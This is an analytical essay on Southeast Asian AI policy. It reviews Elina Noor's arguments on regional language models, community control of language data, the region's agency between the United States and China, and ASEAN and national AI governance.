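Language also affects the cost of using AI. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Tokenizers designed around English and other Latin-script languages tend to break Thai or Burmese into many more pieces. More tokens require more computation, and companies that sell access to models commonly charge by the token, so a Thai user can pay more for the same message. According to the study's annex, Typhoon, a Thai model, handles Thai text 2.62 times more efficiently than ChatGPT-3.5.

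Noor and Kanitroj also ran a small experiment in November and December 2024. They asked ChatGPT and SeaLLM, Alibaba's model for the region, "What is the relationship between language and culture?" in English, Malay and Thai. ChatGPT gave fuller answers than SeaLLM in English and Malay. Both gave detailed answers in Thai, but SeaLLM mixed formal and informal words in the same sentence and wrote some sentences that made little sense. Both models answered the Malay question in Indonesian.

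The experiment used only one question, so it can't establish much. The paper gives its own assessment of the answers, reports no scores, and uses SeaLLM because it was the easiest regional model for a non-technical person to use. The Malay result is also less damning than it looks, because every word in the short question exists in Indonesian too. If anything, the experiment favours the general-purpose model over the regional one.

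### Do better general models make local ones unnecessary?

The study cites an earlier test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to translate 30 sentences in each direction. It got 28 right from Indonesian into English and 19 from English into Indonesian. It got nine right from Sundanese, a language of western Java, and none into Sundanese. The test used an early version of ChatGPT, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

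AI Singapore's choices suggest how much general models have improved. It built the third version of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma 2. In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported a version built on Qwen3-32B, though AI Singapore also built one on Gemma 3. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced version 4.5 in May 2026, again with both Qwen and Gemma bases. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the Qwen version uses Qwen's standard tokenizer and was trained partly to imitate a much larger Qwen model. The project that Noor and Kanitroj presented as an exception now follows the usual practice of building on other developers' models, without its custom tokenizer in these versions.

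The first SEA-LION was trained on a trillion tokens, of which 13 percent, or about 130 billion, were Southeast Asian. The 2025 version, built on Qwen, received an extra 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens, but Qwen had already processed 36 trillion tokens, so the regional addition is roughly 0.3 percent of the total. The true Southeast Asian share is probably higher, since Qwen's original data covered 119 languages and dialects. *OpenSeal* (2026) explains that developers accept this because an existing multilingual model keeps its English and Chinese abilities and gives them a head start in Indonesian and Thai.

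Local tuning still seemed to help. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the Gemma 3 version came fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM, a test suite for the region's languages, and first for Tamil and Filipino. It runs on a laptop but beat much larger systems. TechNode reported that the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. AI Singapore ran that evaluation itself, so the result is not fully independent. The test is still a serious one, and native speakers help plan and build each SEA-HELM dataset, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on a newer version. AI Singapore's related instruction-following test also fails a model that answers in the wrong language, the mistake both chatbots made in Malay. These 2025 rankings do not show how a small local model compares with the strongest general models of late 2026.

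General models have probably removed much of the need for separate models that handle everyday Indonesian or Thai well. This is less clear for smaller languages. AI Singapore's list of fine-tuning languages for the Qwen variant of version 4.5 omits Khmer, Lao and Javanese, all of which version 3 covered.

Noor and Kanitroj also favour local models because, they argue, people who have built one are better placed to negotiate with foreign suppliers or make specific demands of them. This argument is plausible and would hold even if the foreign models were better, but the study gives no example of a government or company winning a concession this way. They also ask whether the region should spend the money on teaching people their own languages instead of on models.

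### When a correct translation is not enough

A model that translates well may still misrepresent the people whose language it uses. Noor and Kanitroj discuss several cases, some more convincing than others.

Balinese historical writing is the most difficult case. In one Indonesian project, speakers of Balinese, Buginese and Minangkabau wrote, translated and checked texts to build datasets in their languages. Balinese has a rich written tradition, so finding text was not the main problem. But its historical writing is not organised around Western chronology, and the scholarship the study draws on finds no Balinese equivalent of "fiction", only degrees of truth linked to how sacred a text's form, language and narrative are. If someone asks a chatbot in English whether a king in such a text really performed a miracle, calling the story a myth would impose a category the writers didn't use,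 but calling it a fact would mislead the person asking. The study suggests that more elaborate tokenization might supply the missing context, but a tokenizer only splits text. Notes from Balinese scholars on how to read each text would be more useful.

The Malay word *kedaulatan* is a weaker case. Dictionaries translate it as "sovereignty", but its root, *daulat*, goes back to Hindu-Buddhist ideas of a mystical power attached to a ruler rather than to territory. Noor and Kanitroj argue that this older sense partly survives in Malaysia's constitutional politics. They may be right, but the English word "sovereign" also means a monarch, and people who call a state sovereign are rarely thinking of one. A model trained on enough modern Malay would learn how people use *kedaulatan* now, whatever its origin.

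The third case concerns climate data. Some Indigenous communities have no words for greenhouse gas emissions, because they did not cause the problem or need to name it. Researchers who collect data in these languages therefore have to help create terms, which bring in outside explanations. A model trained on this data may present those explanations as the community's own view. All languages borrow words, as the authors acknowledge, but there is a risk that nobody records where the new terms came from. The authors also ask whether such a dataset is for the community's future generations or for somebody else.

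### Included in what?

Noor has publicly questioned an assumption behind most proposals for fairer AI, that people want to be in the data. She began to do so around the time of *Raising Standards*, a 2022 Asia Society Policy Institute report on data and AI in Southeast Asia that she wrote with Mark Manantan. In *Ethics, Digital Technologies, & AI* (2022), a Carnegie Council interview about the report, she said its main finding was that the region's technology policies focused on commercial benefit and gave little thought to what she called social justice, including linguistic and ethnic diversity. The report's title referred to raising standards within each country and also to bringing Southeast Asian standards to international forums.

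Noor also said that some Indigenous communities in Oceania and North America had been asked to contribute their languages to datasets and had replied, in her words, "Thanks but no thanks." They regarded the language as sacred, or distrusted the governments and institutions asking for it. She said Southeast Asia had hardly begun to consider that some of its own communities might feel the same.

The 2025 study makes this an explicit right to refuse. It quotes the African scholars Angella Ndaka and Geci Karuri-Sebina, who ask "where are we being included?" and question whose agendas dominate the technology. If a company collects data in a minority language mainly to sell imported products to its speakers, those speakers join a market without gaining control over it. Without the right to refuse, a community is also in a poor position to bargain over terms.

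A right to refuse raises problems that Noor does not resolve. Speakers of a language may disagree, and it is unclear whether elders can refuse on behalf of a teenager who wants a chatbot in that language. It is also hard to refuse after the fact, because developers may already have copied whatever is on the public internet, so the right would mostly protect material that is not yet online, such as oral histories. Noor's 2021 essay describes how some minority and Indigenous communities in Thailand have decided for themselves what to record by running their own censuses, with questions very different from the government's.

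### Who should control a shared language

Many Southeast Asian countries have data protection laws, but Noor and Kanitroj argue that these are the wrong tool because they protect personal data. If a researcher records an elderly woman telling a ritual story, with her permission, and removes her name, the recording may satisfy a privacy law because nobody can identify her from it. But a model can still learn the story and its vocabulary, which belong to the whole community, and nobody asked the other members. It is also hard to separate one community's contribution from a huge training set afterwards.

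The authors therefore want projects to decide from the start who owns language data and who makes decisions about them. They suggest several arrangements. In a data trust, trustees exercise rights over the data and have a legal duty to act in the beneficiaries' interests. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and set the terms themselves, including whether to sell access. A community could also run a model locally, so that neither the model nor the data leaves its control.

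Anthony and colleagues use Māori data sovereignty in New Zealand as their main working example. This is the principle that Māori should govern data about their people, language and knowledge. They cite Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that has developed more protective licences for its data. They also suggest that communities and developers sign agreements covering informed consent and the right to opt out of particular uses.

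These proposals conflict with the openness Noor also values. Regional developers depend on open models and datasets, and usually release their own work openly. AI Singapore published the Qwen version of SEA-LION 4.5 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it for almost anything. A community that put its stories into a dataset on those terms could not realistically withdraw them. Closed ownership can also hurt the people it ought to help. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, wanted to use the African-language versions of religious texts available in more than 300 languages, but could not do so freely because the Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States held the copyright.

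"Digital sovereignty" can mean a state's control of its technology or a community's control of its data, and the two are easy to confuse. GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, developed a model called Sahabat-AI with AI Singapore, and Noor quotes its description as "a testament to Indonesia's commitment to AI sovereignty". Its first versions were built on SEA-LION models, which were themselves based on models from Meta and Google. Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, reports that GoTo released a model for Indonesian and four regional languages in October 2026, free and open to commercial use. Governments seem comfortable with this kind of dependence on foreign models. At a 2026 summit in Jakarta, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore and Indonesia call for a pragmatic approach to AI sovereignty*, the two countries' governments rejected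 the idea that sovereignty means technological self-sufficiency and argued for pragmatic choices. That may be sensible for a state choosing suppliers, but it does not settle whether speakers of Balinese or Sundanese have any say in how developers use their languages.

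## Southeast Asia's agency between the United States and China

Noor uses "agency" to mean the capacity of a smaller state or region to influence the terms on which it deals with larger powers, though she doesn't define it formally. In *Southeast Asia and the China-US Fight for Tech Supremacy*, Noor (2023) says agency requires countries to be clear about their own and their shared priorities, and to talk more with other parts of the majority world, notably Latin America and Africa. In an earlier essay, *Understanding Southeast Asia’s Digital Landscape, Calculus, and Agency* (2022), she makes the more modest request that ASEAN countries attend international discussions on technology, as observers if necessary, even if they invent little of it themselves.

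Agency in this sense is different from neutrality, because a neutral country could treat Washington and Beijing identically and still sign whatever contract each drafted. Agency is also different from self-sufficiency, since Noor wants the region to have as many partners as possible and systems that work together. A country that imports all its chips still has some agency if it can change suppliers, inspect what it buys or refuse a condition.

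The hardest distinction to apply is between agency and simply profiting from the rivalry, because money and influence often arrive together.

### Chip packaging and the Arm agreement

Malaysia does about 13 percent of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing. In these "back-end" steps, factories cut finished wafers into chips, encase them and check that they work. Making the wafers, known as the "front end", is more technically demanding. When the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to expand its own front-end production, Malaysia offered to package the output, as Noor recounts in her April 2025 essay for APLN. Malaysia also gained from companies that wanted a second location outside China or Taiwan.

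Here Malaysia is mostly profiting from the rivalry between the United States and China. It responded skilfully to decisions that other governments had made and could reverse. Its 13 percent market share does give it some bargaining power, but the essay gives no example of Malaysia using that share to win a concession.

Malaysia's agreement with Arm, the British chip designer controlled by Japan's SoftBank, is a better candidate. Malaysia will pay USD 250 million over ten years for chip designs, technology licences and know-how, so that its companies can design AI chips as well as package them. If the agreement works, Malaysia will have engineers who can judge foreign technology, and it may have products that foreign customers need. Malaysia will still depend on Arm's licences and probably on foreign factories to make the most advanced chips. The spending is also small for this industry, averaging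 USD 25 million a year.

Noor also sees a risk in the region's reliance on data centres. Southeast Asian governments had already committed heavily to them when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with cheap, capable models that raised doubts about how much computing power AI needs. She thinks the governments may still be right about the economics, but she worries more about whether a warming region should devote so much energy and water to data centres at all.

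### Pressure over undersea cables

Noor discusses undersea cables in *Entangled*, a February 2024 article from the Center for Indo-Pacific Affairs, starting with their nineteenth-century history. Telegraph companies insulated the first cables with gutta-percha, a latex from trees native to Southeast Asia. Workers felled whole trees for small amounts of it, and the trees disappeared from parts of the region. Noor wrote in November 2025 that this early role in connecting the world came at the expense of the region's "agency, independence, and sovereignty". Some local suppliers profited from the trade, but foreign industrialists and politicians controlled it.

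Noor's main modern case is SeaMeWe 6, a cable between Southeast Asia and Western Europe. HMN Technologies, a Chinese company in which Huawei once held a majority, was the leading bidder because it was much cheaper than its American rival, SubCom. US officials reportedly offered the telecoms companies behind the project incentives and warned them about sanctions, and the companies chose SubCom. China Telecom and China Mobile then withdrew. Other members paid more to fill the gap, and two Southeast Asian companies, Telekom Malaysia and Indonesia's Telin, later joined on terms that the United States had changed.

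China has applied pressure too. It was slow to grant permits for another cable through the South China Sea, and in some cases asked companies to reroute cables before they had applied for permits. Meta and Google have instead planned cables along a longer, more expensive route through the Java Sea. The Philippine company PLDT put its landing stations for one of these cables on coasts facing the Pacific. That brings investment to two provinces and makes it harder for China to damage the connection deliberately. PLDT leaned towards the American side because that suited the Philippines, which is arguably a better example of agency than careful balance would have been.

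Noor proposes a council of officials, industry leaders and foreign policy specialists that would consider projects like the SeaMeWe 6 undersea cable as a whole. The council might have warned the companies behind the cable earlier about the political risk of the cheaper bid, but it could not have removed the threat of sanctions.

### The three-tier framework for AI chips

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced American AI chips and the parameters of advanced models. Close allies and trusted partners had the freest access. More than 100 countries, including most of ASEAN, were in the second tier and could buy chips up to a cap Washington set. The third tier, for countries of concern and those under US arms embargoes, faced the tightest restrictions. No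 ASEAN member was in the top tier, although the Philippines and Thailand are US treaty allies.

Noor's April essay discusses the framework as current policy, but on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with the countries in the second tier. Those countries' annoyance may therefore have influenced the decision, but they had no part in writing or withdrawing the rule, and other US controls on chips remained. In December 2025, Noor still described Malaysia and Singapore as caught between competing sets of rules on semiconductors.

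### Malaysia's "and"

In the three cases, governments and companies respond to pressure, mostly with few options. Noor's commentaries on Malaysian foreign policy give a more confident account of how a smaller country can act. In *US-China rivalry* (2025), Noor called it a "lazy, tired trope" to treat Southeast Asia as a prize that one power wins and the other loses. China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner for 16 years running, while the United States has consistently been among its top three sources of foreign direct investment. Malaysia's defence ties with the United States are much older than those with China.

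Noor's *On China and the US, Malaysia Can Walk and Chew Gum* makes the same point about Malaysia's memberships. Malaysia negotiated to join one Asian trade pact that included China and another that included the United States, and ratified the first and the successor to the second in the same year. It planned to apply to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, while still taking part in an American-led economic framework. By December, Noor (2025) had summarized the policy in *When It Comes to Superpower Geopolitics, Malaysia Is Staunchly Nonpartisan* as a preference for "and" over "or".

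Her defence of particular decisions is less convincing. When critics said that a 2024 joint statement with Beijing moved Malaysia closer to China's position on Taiwan, Noor replied that it merely restated a 1974 communiqué. But in the passages she quotes, the 2024 wording is stronger. The 1974 text "acknowledges the position of the Chinese Government" that Taiwan is part of China, while in 2024 Malaysia itself recognised Taiwan as Chinese territory and promised not to support calls for its independence. On the South China Sea, Noor says that Malaysia speaks softly in public but sends frequent protest notes and refuses to give way in its own waters. This may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check private diplomacy.

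The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 is a harder test of Malaysia's agency. As Kristina Fong, a researcher at a Singapore institute, explains in Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, the agreement discourages Malaysia from giving preferential economic treatment to a country that "jeopardises essential US interests". If Malaysia does so anyway, US tariffs on its goods return to 24 percent. Noor acknowledges how unpopular the agreement was. By early December 2025, Malaysians had filed about 140 police reports about it, and a former attorney-general had called it the worst agreement since independence. She treats this mainly as evidence that leaning too far towards either power loses a Malaysian government votes. The agreement is also evidence that a government committed to working with both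 powers accepted a clause pushing it to choose between them.

### The ASEAN AI Guide

A regional set of rules could in principle give each government more weight than it has alone. ASEAN's main attempt for AI is the guide that its digital ministers released in February 2024. ASEAN describes it as a practical guide for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, such as systems that predict or classify, for commercial purposes. It excludes military uses. Its seven principles are:

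- transparency and explainability;
- fairness and equity;
- security and safety;
- human-centricity;
- privacy and data governance;
- accountability and integrity;
- robustness and reliability.

A company puts these into practice by giving staff clear responsibilities, assessing risks, checking its data and telling customers when it uses AI. The risk assessment determines how much human involvement a system needs. For example, a bank might let software recommend products without supervision, but require an employee to approve its loan decisions.

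The guide is voluntary and does not override any national law. Most of its text addresses businesses, and four of its six case studies come from companies, though shorter sections advise governments. Even so, Brunei cited it as a key source for its own AI guide in 2025, according to Fulcrum.

The supplement on generative AI, which ASEAN (2025) released that January, is for policymakers. It covers six risks that the first guide had named:

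- mistakes, and people's tendency to treat the software as human;
- false answers and disinformation;
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud;
- infringement of intellectual property;
- breaches of privacy and confidentiality;
- the spread of biases in the training data.

ASEAN's expanded AI guide makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, labelling the origin of content and safety research. It largely defers the risks of the most advanced models, on the grounds that such models were not yet widespread in ASEAN. *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025) reported that governments adopt the recommendations voluntarily.

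Noor welcomed the first guide's warnings about bias, but in her commentary for the South China Morning Post she doubted that rules tailored to profit-driven businesses could guarantee social equity. A company can document its data thoroughly without ever asking whether it should build the product. She suggested that ASEAN consider AI equally under all three of its pillars, that the multidisciplinary advisers the guide recommends include historians and anthropologists, and that the region learn from African and Latin American work on AI.

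The first suggestion addresses a gap, because the digital ministers belong to the economic pillar and the guide excludes military AI. It also now has a precedent. Noor (2025), in *Malaysia's Year as ASEAN Chair*, reports that Malaysia arranged the first joint meeting of ASEAN's foreign and economic ministers after a regional task force concluded that governments could no longer separate economics from security. The meeting was about trade shocks, but the same format would work for AI.

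Historians could help with old ethnic categories in official records, since a bank's engineers may not know where a category came from or whom it leaves out. But on average, about 97 percent of enterprises in Southeast Asian countries are small or medium-sized, and few of these could hire a historian. A shared panel that advises regulators would be more realistic.

Noor also wanted bolder contributions from the region, and in *Great Power Competition in Technology* (March 2025) urged it to review existing governance models critically before rushing to "copy-paste" and tweak them. The 2024 guide drew on documents from Singapore, the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, so the criticism has some force. But a company that sells in several markets has good reason to want familiar rules, and eleven governments that decide by consensus can agree on borrowed principles much faster than on new ones.

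### People-centred AI

Noor set out her fullest alternative in an April 2025 essay for APLN. She questioned both terms in "Inclusivity and Sustainability", Malaysia's theme for its year as ASEAN chair. She repeated her doubts about inclusion and pointed out that sustainability can mean that an investment stays profitable or that a river keeps its water. A data centre may achieve the first at the expense of the second. She proposed that ASEAN adopt "people-centred, people-oriented", a phrase it already uses about itself, as the guiding principle for AI from design to retirement.

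Her best example is a technical team in Colombia that planned to automate *calado*, a traditional kind of embroidery. During the design phase, the team worked with the women who make it and realised that automation would devalue and replace them. It instead built a physical interface on which the embroiderers could try out new patterns before sewing them on fabric. If the team had only asked how to include the embroiderers, it might have trained them to operate the machine that replaced them. It was able to choose differently because it consulted them while it could still change the product.

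The obvious objection is that the method may not scale. The project concerned one craft, and Noor gives no figures for its cost or results. A government that buys a language model from abroad can't redesign it with every group of users. Noor doesn't answer this objection, though governments could use part of the method without custom-built tools. Indonesia, for instance, is adding AI to social assistance programmes for tens of millions of families, according to Marketing-Interactive. Before signing a contract, officials could ask a sample of recipients which decisions they would accept from software and how they would want to appeal. This would cost little, but it would be pointless if the ministry had already decided to buy.

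There is little sign that Malaysia took up the idea during its chairmanship. Noor's review of the year praises Malaysia's diplomacy as chair, including an upgraded trade agreement with China and a summit with China and the Gulf states, but does not discuss AI.

### Working with China

In *ASEAN-China Digital Cooperation* (2025), Noor identifies a different danger from each power. The United States may coerce ASEAN countries into avoiding Chinese products. China may become so important to their digital systems that they lose leverage, for example during a crisis in the South China Sea. She considers disengagement from China a "nonstarter" and proposes three things:

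- closer scrutiny of the technical, security and political risks of joint projects;
- a common ASEAN position, with shared standards and pooled regulatory capacity;
- joint work with China on governance, such as studies of AI's effects in emerging economies and ways to hold someone accountable when an algorithm causes harm.

Noor's own cases show a difficulty with the common position. Malaysia, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines have all sought chip investment from many of the same countries. The pattern is similar for data centres. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* reports that in 2024 Google committed USD 1 billion to Thailand and Microsoft USD 2.2 billion to Malaysia, and that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud matched such investments. A government that makes stricter demands than its neighbours may lose the project to one of them. Members also judge the risks differently. Vietnam kept Chinese suppliers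 out of its 5G networks and Singapore partly did, while Malaysia and Indonesia were more open to them.

Noor replies that a "united front" would earn China's respect. The logic is sound, because if all eleven ASEAN members required the same security audit of cloud providers, none would lose investment by asking for one. But each would then be tempted to offer a quiet exemption, and ASEAN cannot punish a member that does. Common rules on a narrow subject, such as audits of public contracts, seem more likely to survive than a general position on China.

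Joint rule-making is also risky because China has far more researchers and money for the work than any ASEAN member, so it could easily set the agenda. It would also be awkward to study accountability with Chinese officials if a Chinese product had caused the harm. Noor argues that the region should take part as an "active stakeholder rather than a passive recipient", and that the closer scrutiny should apply at the same time. She leaves open whether the two sides can avoid the old patterns of extraction.

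So far China has had more influence on the region's technology than on its rules. Fulcrum notes that China's AI principles have gained much less traction in Southeast Asia than those of the OECD or the EU, while Chinese models' share of global use rose from 13 to about 30 percent during 2025. Lee (2026), writing for American policymakers, argues that China has a better plan than the United States for winning the commercial contest in the region's developing economies. If he is right, the scrutiny Noor wants is more urgent than the joint studies.

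### Does "sovereign AI" give a country control?

Some governments have tried to gain agency by building their own AI systems. In *The Sovereignty Trap*, Eric Orlowski of the National University of Singapore argues that governments pursuing "sovereign AI" often confuse possession with control. A government with a national model may still rely on foreign chips and cloud services, and the model's prestige can draw money away from testing, procurement and regulation. He would rather countries learned to evaluate the systems they buy, avoided dependence on one supplier and pooled their expertise.

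David Lam makes the opposite case in Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. He opens with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. In late December 2025, a new feature let users generate sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok within weeks and lifted the bans only after xAI restricted the feature. Lam sees this as a warning about dependence on foreign models. It seems to fit Orlowski's argument better, since three countries that didn't own the model got the change they wanted by restricting access to their markets. Authorities elsewhere were also pressing xAI, so the bans may not have been decisive. RSIS's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* (2026) nevertheless describes the three countries as "setting the pace" on global norms for AI.

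Noor is somewhere between the two. She favours local language models, but her idea of agency never required owning everything.

In Jakarta in 2026, Singapore and Indonesia took a position close to Orlowski's. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said she chose technology for its performance, affordability, security and resilience, not for where it came from, according to Marketing-Interactive. Her Indonesian counterpart, Meutya Hafid, added that economic value should stay in the country. Noor would presumably agree about avoiding blocs. But Teo's criteria help a government choose among existing products, while Noor also wants the region to influence which products and rules exist.

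### New national rules and two rival initiatives

Some governments have moved well beyond the voluntary guide. Vietnam enacted Southeast Asia's first AI law in December 2025, and its provisions take effect in stages over four years from March 2026. According to Fulcrum, the law adapts the EU's approach. It also sorts AI systems by risk, but it uses fewer categories and looks at a system's impact more than its use. Thailand's draft law stalled for about two years because officials had modelled it on the EU's and then had to rework it for local conditions. The current version would let the authorities for each sector, such as finance or health, decide what counts as high-risk. This is roughly the critical review of foreign models that Noor asked for, though countries are doing it individually rather than through ASEAN.

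The gap between members is also widening. As of early 2026, Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had yet to put personal data protection laws into effect, so they would have to do much more than Singapore to meet a common standard. Governments hope a proposed regional agreement on the digital economy will narrow the differences. Hafid complained that a large technology company now has to deal with "11 countries with 11 sets of the rules".

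Both powers have organised their own groupings. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 as a forum for global AI governance. By September 2026, Southeast Asia was caught between the two, according to *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026). Under the logic of "and", however, a country could join both. Noor had suggested in December 2025 that ASEAN use China's proposal to take an active part in writing rules, and had also said that its members should agree on their priorities first. Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and signed on its own behalf.
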